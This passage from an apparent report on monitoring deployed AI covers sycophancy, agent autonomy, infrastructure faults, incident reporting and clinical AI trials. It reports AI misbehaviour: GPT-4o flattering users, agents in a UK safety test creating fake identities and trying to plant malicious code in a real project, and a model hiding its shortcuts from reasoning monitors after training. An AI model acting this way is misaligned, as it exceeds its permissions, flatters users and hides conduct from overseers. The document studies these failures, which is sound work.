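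The researchers also rated conversations for emotional attachment and dependence, such as a user feeling unable to get through the day without Claude. Conversations with stronger signs of dependence were more likely to have potential for harm. This is a correlation within single conversations, so it doesn't show that Claude made anyone dependent.

The rates depend heavily on the automated grader. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the grader wrongly rated one in 20 of those as severe, these mistakes alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the published figure. The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the measured rates.

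Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what happened next. They also found signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief (0.048%) or regretting a message Claude had written (0.018%). They regard these rates as lower bounds because many people never return to tell Claude what happened.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine what caused the increase, partly because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

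### How much freedom people give agents

Capability tests can estimate how long an agent could work alone, but measuring how long people let it do so requires data from actual use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending an email.

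A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

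That is plausible, but another possibility is that experienced users attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some people who disliked the agent must also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the most experienced users are a selected group. An interruption also doesn't show that the user noticed the right problem.

Anthropic could see individual tool calls by customers' own agents but could not reliably link them into sessions. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible. The first figure is probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic also could not tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated, and several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security tests.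 The sample counts calls, so one agent that makes 1,000 small edits counts as much as 1,000 agents that each send one email.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

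Before release, the update looked good in offline tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour. The small share of users who received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not specifically flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to rely on the offline and A/B results and released the update.

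The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a problem that lasted only a few days could reach a very large number of them.

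In its early explanation, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval encourages it, and a test based on approval will favour the more flattering model. Sharma and colleagues later found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings to potentially harmful conversations, which is consistent with this, though they studied a different company's model. A larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

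A direct measure of sycophancy would have been more useful, and OpenAI promised to add one to its release checks. It also said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results looked good. These changes should catch the same problem next time, but they rely on somebody having anticipated the behaviour, or on managers listening when testers vaguely sense that something is wrong.

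### Faults in the software around the model

A model's answers can get worse even when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains three faults in the company's infrastructure that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers greatly increased that share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

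The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some servers. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

The third involved how the software chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from the probabilities the model computes. A compiler bug sometimes made the software overlook the most probable token. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this bug with a workaround in December 2024, and they removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

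Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its regular evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so engineers could not identify a single cause from the complaints.

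About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of messages misrouted could still be much lower, because people send many messages. If each message had an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, about 30% of people who sent 36 messages would be affected. In reality, the system tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server, so some people were affected much more than the average user.

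User reports also helped Anthropic find the remaining faults. After it had fixed the compiler problem for one model, complaints led it to suspect that Claude Opus 3 had the same problem. Its public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 on 12 September and declared the incident resolved on 17 September. According to the postmortem linked from that notice, one of the fixes was still being rolled out to Amazon's platform.

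Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Running them there matters because a test on a separate copy of the model could not have found the routing fault, however many questions it contained.

### Testing hosted models from outside

Customers can try to detect such changes themselves by sending a hosted model the same questions at intervals. In the best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether certain numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

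Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would go from a nearly perfect score to a very low one without getting worse at mathematics. Much of the drop on the programming test came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code.

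Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. A model that always gave the same answer would score about the same on an even mixture of primes and non-primes. The newer version did worse with those prompts, though different prompts might have restored the old performance. The formatting change would have broken any customer's software that ran the output directly, even though it was not a loss of ability.

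An outside test today should therefore include questions with different correct answers, separate format from content, and repeat each question to measure ordinary variation. Even a well-designed test would have had difficulty detecting Anthropic's routing fault in early August, because only about eight of every 1,000 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers. If Claude normally answered 90% correctly and got all eight wrong, its score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Detecting a drop that small takes more than 5,000 questions.

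Vadlamani and colleagues describe wider obstacles to auditing deployed AI systems, the most obvious of which is limited access. A company's own staff can inspect its models and training, and approved auditors or regulators may see some of this, but outside researchers and users can usually observe only inputs and outputs. Outsiders may still notice real-world behaviour that never appears in a controlled test, so neither insiders nor outsiders have a complete view.

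Auditors also need a rule for which uses are reasonable enough to count, since a model may fail because someone used it unreasonably. If software applies that rule to filter millions of conversations, its mistakes affect the audit's result.

Companies can also prepare for a known test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars met emissions limits in official tests but not on the road. Auditors can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts and realistic requests. Finally, an audit may find a problem that the company has to fix quickly in a live system, with no time to retrain the model.

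### Collecting reports from the public

User complaints exposed the faults at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but mostly through social media and general feedback. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic approach, in which people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences to an administrator. The administrator looks for patterns over time and acts when the reports meet some condition. This role could be filled by the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

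Their model is the US reporting system for adverse reactions to vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, since some people would have developed it anyway. Officials investigate when such reports arrive more often than the background rate would suggest. Reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination could prompt further research in this way.

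Doctors who use an AI tool to write up medical appointments might submit the tool's text along with their corrections. If many of the corrections concerned medicines that patients have to take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and ask the supplier for a fix, even if no individual doctor had noticed the pattern.

Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to assess 10,000 loan applicants, 2,000 of whom belong to a minority group. A charity receives 80 complaints of unfair refusal, 40 from the minority and 40 from everyone else. The complaint rates are 2% and 0.5%, a fourfold difference far too large for chance to explain. But the difference could arise without discrimination if members of the minority were four times as likely to complain about the same treatment. If the charity has good reason to think they are at most twice as likely to complain, at least a twofold difference in treatment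 remains.

To make this comparison, the charity would need to know how many people applied from each group, and it may not have those numbers, although the bank does. Reports can therefore reveal a new kind of problem long before anyone can estimate how common it is.

Social media is a poor substitute for a reporting system because problems that make good posts get more attention there. GPT-4o's sycophancy was easy to demonstrate and often funny, and it affected nearly everyone. Posts about a less entertaining fault that affects only a few people might never spread. Social media can still provide useful early signs. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum in which descriptions of using it for therapy or companionship grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted this growth almost as it happened, but they could not have worked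 out from the posts how common such use was.

Dai and colleagues know of no such reporting system in mainstream use for AI. Such a system also depends on people recognising that something went wrong, and users who enjoy flattery or believe a false answer have no reason to report it.

### An incident during a safety test

Some incidents happen during testing, when the model under test can reach real systems. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its tests of how well AI agents could solve cybersecurity problems. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

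The models created fake identities online and tried, among other things, to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute reported no real-world harm. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often the public versions would do this.

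The design of the test was one possible cause. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also not realised that they needed to tell the models to avoid social engineering. Another possible cause was that Mythos 5 treated the situation as fictional, though AISI's first account described the evidence on this as mixed.

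In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. If the cause was a task with no solution, the behaviour could happen again in ordinary use, where agents can also be given such tasks. If the model thought nothing in the test was real, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

Investigators can try to separate such causes by rerunning the situation with one detail changed, for example with a task that has a solution. If the attacks stop, the impossible task was probably part of the cause. But a rerun is still a test, so the model's awareness of being tested could also change the result.

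Similar incidents can happen when a model has internet access by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier cases in which Claude models, also running without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had internet access only because of a mistake in another company's test environment.

### What incident databases can support

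Several organisations collect incidents from many AI systems. Dai and colleagues describe the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which gathers news stories from around the world, and an MIT repository that adds categories to the first database's entries. (Some laws also require companies to report serious incidents.)

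Most of the entries describe news events. One concerns police in New Orleans who used facial recognition software despite a ban. This is useful evidence about how police use the technology, but it doesn't record a particular error by the software, so it can't show a developer which faces the software gets wrong.

A well-documented entry can show that a kind of harm has happened at least once, which is enough to justify a test for it. A collection of entries can help a developer list possible harms before release, or help a regulator find similar cases in different industries. These uses don't require the collection to be complete.

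Estimating an incident rate requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of conversations, and the share of incidents that get reported. Suppose a database records 40 chatbot incidents in one year and 80 in the next. If people held three times as many conversations in the second year, recorded incidents per conversation fell by a third. If journalists also became twice as likely to report an incident, the true rate fell by two thirds. The database contains neither the number of conversations nor the share of incidents that reached the news.

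News coverage also affects which harms get counted. Journalists are probably more likely to report a chatbot update that flatters millions of people than a fault that spoils 0.8% of requests or a sepsis model that misses a few more patients each month. Dai and colleagues conclude that these incident databases can support only approximate counts of news events by type and severity. A category with no entries may be safe, or journalists may not have heard about its failures.

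## Trials with users: outcomes, explanations and reliance

Usage records and complaints can show what happened while people used a system, but not what would have happened without it. Finding that out takes an experiment, which tests the system and its users together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complicated written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% for those with access and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

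The trial was small and GPT-4 is an old model, but anyone who saw only the model's own score would have expected a much larger benefit. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

### From silent running to randomised trials

When a system runs silently, as the sepsis model did at first, staff don't see its scores, so it doesn't affect anyone's care. The hospital can compare the scores with outcomes, and learn how many flags a night shift would get and whether blood results arrive in time to be useful. It can also compare two versions more precisely by running both on the same patients. However, it can't learn how nurses would respond to a flag.

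In a staged release, a few people use the system first, and more join if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage a bad system can do. It is less useful for showing benefit, because in a hospital, an improvement on the first ward might be due to the season or to an unusually enthusiastic head nurse. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework written mostly by Google staff, place silent trials, pilots and staged rollouts just before broad deployment. They would add usability tests that allow for the time users need to learn a new tool.

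An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version of a live system. Random assignment keeps factors such as the season or a change of head nurse from biasing the comparison, but the result still depends on what the company chose to measure. For example, users liked a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Both versions could also be worse than having no system, which a test comparing only the two would not show.

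A randomised trial can answer that last question because it compares outcomes with and without the system. Researchers fix the main outcome and the sample size in advance. When a system advises staff, they often can't randomise individual patients, because a nurse who has learned from the system's flags may also treat patients in the control group differently. Instead, they randomise nurses, wards or clinics, which is called cluster randomisation.

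This costs statistical power because patients of the same nurse tend to have similar outcomes. With *m* patients per nurse and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number of patients grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

If each cluster has 90 patients and the correlation between outcomes within a cluster is 0.01, the design effect is 1.89, so a trial of 9,000 patients gives about as much information as one with 4,800 independent patients.

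### Loosening oversight in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The app is for adults without severe acne and can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. Doctors' oversight loosens in stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
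2. For up to 500 more patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review only a sample.

Published accounts differ on how often prescriptions are reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that two doctors approve each prescription at first, later reviews happen at least weekly, and the final sample is 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

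If doctors would agree with 90% of the app's prescriptions in the long run, the app has about a 6% chance of reaching agreement on 95 out of 100. If they would agree with 93%, the chance is 29%. Testing the app on 100 patients is therefore enough to stop a clearly inadequate system, but often not one that falls slightly short. Even if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be about 6 in 1,000, by the rule of three.

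The agreement rate may also be too high, because the doctors are reviewing a prescription the app has already written. They might approve a cream they would not have chosen themselves. A stricter test would have doctors prescribe before seeing the app's choice.

In the third stage, rare mistakes will be hard to find by sampling. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong for the patient, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of containing none of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with mistakes that patients notice.

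The announced stages don't include a group of patients randomly assigned to ordinary care, so the pilot can show whether doctors accept the app's prescriptions but not whether patients' skin improves more than it otherwise would. Outside analysis is still possible, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to share de-identified patient data with auditors vetted by the state. The agreement also specifies that the state's permission is not an endorsement.

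Doctors were to review more patients in an earlier Utah pilot, in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The larger numbers seem sensible, since a mistake with a diabetes drug can do far more harm than a mistake with an acne cream.

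### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial shows how much more a randomised design can establish. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

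Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI, and screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Finding more cancers is not necessarily better for patients, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was less than 20% worse, which is the reversed kind of test a hospital needs when it wants evidence that a system is good enough. The upper end of the interval was just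 below the required 1.20, so the trial met its aim, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This figure needs some care, because it is calculated as

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have made the woman ill, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. Sánchez points out that the trial's published analyses did not cover such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

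The evidence also comes from one country and one product. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, concludes that a new screening programme cannot rely on average accuracy figures without testing the software locally.

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o checks a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinician who thought a baby had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

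An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), examined the tool in live care. Muriuki (2025) reports in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* that across about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better when their clinician had the tool. The trial randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

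The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 patients in the trial and those without it saw 24. In an invented example of how this can reverse a result, the tool cuts treatment failures by a fifth at two clinics, from 1% to 0.8% of patients at clinic X and from 4% to 3.2% at clinic Y, which has sicker patients. If 80% of the patients without the tool come from X, but only half of those with it do, the overall failure rate is 1.6% without the tool and 2.0% with it, so the tool looks harmful.

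The trial therefore leaves open whether patients benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told reporters that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8% would take roughly that many, even if each patient's outcome were independent of the others.

Expert reviewers rated the notes of clinicians with the tool more highly. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Some of the difference could come from better note-writing, since the tool reads the notes and prompts clinicians to fill gaps in them. The specific practices the researchers checked, such as correct use of antibiotics, showed no clear difference, except that clinicians with the tool identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes.

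The clinicians also often didn't follow the advice fully. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. A more accurate model would do little to change this, but changing how the alerts appear or allowing more time per patient might. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* acknowledges that the results could also differ where care is already better.

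### Reusing data when the model changes

AI products are often updated before a trial of them ends. The Swedish researchers used version 1.7 of their software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but the two versions gave that score to almost the same share of interval cancers. This comparison can't show how the newer version would have changed the trial's outcomes, and repeating a trial of 100,000 women for each update is not feasible.

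*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes BRIDGE, a cheaper way to test a new model when an older one has already been through a trial. It applies to models that flag high-risk patients for extra care. A patient whom both models flag would get the same care under either. The old trial already contains evidence about such patients, so researchers mainly need to recruit people whom only the new model flags.

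Let c be the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flagged. The effect of the extra care among everyone the new model flags is

effect = c · (effect where both models flag) + (1 − c) · (effect where only the new model flags).

For example, suppose c is 60%, and the extra care prevents 10 bad outcomes per 100 patients flagged by both models and 2 per 100 flagged only by the new one. The overall effect is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 per 100. Assuming that the old result still held would give an estimate of 10 per 100.

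If the two trials would otherwise be the same size and both models flag the same share of patients, the number of new patients needed falls from N to N · (1 − c), where c is the share of patients flagged by the new model that the previous model also flagged. Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial that offers extra MRI scans to women at high risk of breast cancer. An ordinary trial would need 20,392 women. The previous model had flagged 46.6% of the women flagged by the new one, so they could reuse 9,503 records and save about $2.85 million in scans.

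The saving depends on how similar the models are. Across six pairs of real models for breast cancer, heart disease and sepsis, the overlap among the top 5% of patients ranged from 2.5% to 64.8%. The overlap was lowest when the old model had learned to predict something else, such as breast density instead of cancer.

The larger problem is assuming that patients flagged by both models would have the same outcomes in a new trial as in the old one. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for checking this assumption, which covers the patients, the definition of the outcome, the care that follows a flag, and how closely clinicians comply. In their example, more high-risk women start taking a preventive drug, which would lower cancer rates and make the old records misleading. The checks can reveal some changes of this kind but can't rule out all of them.

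BRIDGE would also be hard to apply to a tool like AI Consult. It assumes that clinicians act on the recommendation, and that the same recommendation leads to the same care whichever model produced it. But clinicians in Kenya followed less than a fifth of the red alerts in full, and a chatbot's advice varies in wording.

### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Many people hope that explanations will help users decide when to follow a system and when to overrule it. To do that, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually did, and useful to the person reading it.

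Testers can check faithfulness as soon as a trained model exists. If the sepsis model gives a patient a 23% risk and the explanation is "breathing rate rising since noon", they can replace the rising rate with a steady one and run the model again. If the risk stays at 23%, the explanation is wrong. According to Sánchez, the main complaints about explanations that separate software computes after the prediction are that they only approximate the model's computation, that small changes in the input can alter them, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

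Testing whether a model is useful requires users and has to include cases where the model is wrong. For example, a nurse might see 100 flags, 50 of them wrong.

| | Correct flags followed | False flags followed | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 60 |
| An explanation that only raises trust | 80% | 60% | 60 |
| An explanation that helps the nurse tell them apart | 80% | 30% | 75 |

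The two explanations could produce the same result in a survey asking nurses whether they trusted the model more, or in a test that used only correct flags.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim set out the standard classification of interpretability tests in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In an application-grounded test, real users do their real task, such as nurses deciding whom to examine. A human-grounded test uses a simplified task that ordinary volunteers can do, such as predicting the model's output from its explanation. A functionally grounded test involves no people and measures a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a model. This last kind costs by far the least, but someone has to show separately that the stand-in is related to people's decisions.

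One of the better user studies, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without help. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions, and by 4.4 points in total when the predictions came with explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray.

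The researchers also tested models that they had deliberately biased. These lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The highlighted areas should have shown clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong things, but most of the harm remained. The clinicians judged written cases, so the exact numbers may not apply on a ward, but the test is close to the situation in which people most want explanations to work.

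### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that the trouble comes from explaining complicated models after the fact, and that people making high-stakes decisions should instead use models simple enough to read. The model is then its own explanation, as with the points score for sepsis, so the explanation can't be unfaithful.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such a model helps users. In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. The model had either two or eight inputs. Some participants could see how it weighted each input, while others saw only its prediction.

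People who could see the workings of a two-input model were better at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them.

The participants were volunteers, not estate agents. Someone who uses a model regularly, such as a nurse who uses the same points score every night, might learn where it fails. A readable model also has advantages that this experiment didn't measure, such as letting a committee inspect it before release and remove an absurd rule. But readability is not proof that users will make better decisions.

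### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and both users and automated graders treat this text as an explanation. Like other explanations, it may not reflect what led to the answer, and it may persuade readers more than it informs them.

Researchers can test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option from the one the model first chose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the hint may be too unimportant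 for a model to mention. More recent evidence suggests that training can make the problem worse.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer shortcuts.

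A team that measured shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google cites this accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The percentages come from one case at one company, so they are weak evidence about other models, but the case shows that a faithfulness test can go out of date when the developer trains the model further. Each new version needs its own test, preferably with tasks where testers can detect a shortcut from the model's actions alone.

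### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept automated advite even when other information contradicts it. Sánchez reviews several experiments on it. In one, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

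| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

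A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Another team tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually high number of errors, but the effect could easily go unnoticed in a larger trial. Suppose the AI marks 90% of cancers. With its help, readers find 95% of the marked cancers and 39% of the rest, or 89% overall. Without it, they would have found 85% of the same marked cancers and 71% of the rest, or 84% overall. Overall detection improves even though readers find far fewer of the cancers that the AI misses. Researchers should therefore report results separately for the cases the system gets wrong.

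In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's advice on six cases. For one group, the advice contained serious mistakes in three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the rest. The course therefore did not eliminate the effect of faulty advice. The trial doesn't show whether it reduced the effect, because every participant had taken the course.

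The Kenyan clinicians had nearly the opposite problem, since they often didn't follow advice that experts considered good. Reliance on a system seems to depend on the task and the setting, so a hospital has to measure it among its own staff. One possible reason for the difference, which nobody has tested directly, is that some advice is easier to check. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much thought as reaching one.

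### Skill after long use

Most trials end before users have had time to change their habits. In colonoscopy, software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, while the doctor moves the camera. In a trial of 685 patients, using the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. This result does not show how well the same doctors would find adenomas months later with the software switched off.

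Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

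Loss of skill is one possible cause. Doctors who had got used to a box appearing around each growth may have searched less carefully without it. But nobody assigned the centres or the patients at random, and the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas, for example if doctors tended to use the software for patients they were more worried about and left lower-risk patients for the ordinary procedure. The decline remained after statistical adjustment (an odds ratio of 0.69), but adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers recorded. Seasonal changes or a busier schedule could also have contributed.

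Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or disappear after doctors had worked without the software for a while. To separate these explanations, researchers could have centres introduce the software at randomly chosen dates and, throughout the study, randomly assign some patients to colonoscopy without it. They would follow the same doctors for a year or more.

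## What surveys and reviews find about monitoring in practice

Trials and field studies cover only a few of the AI systems in use. To learn how much the rest are monitored, researchers have questioned practitioners, read regulators' files and scored companies on what they publish. Many of these figures measure what organisations report, which can differ a lot from what they do.

### Six kinds of monitoring

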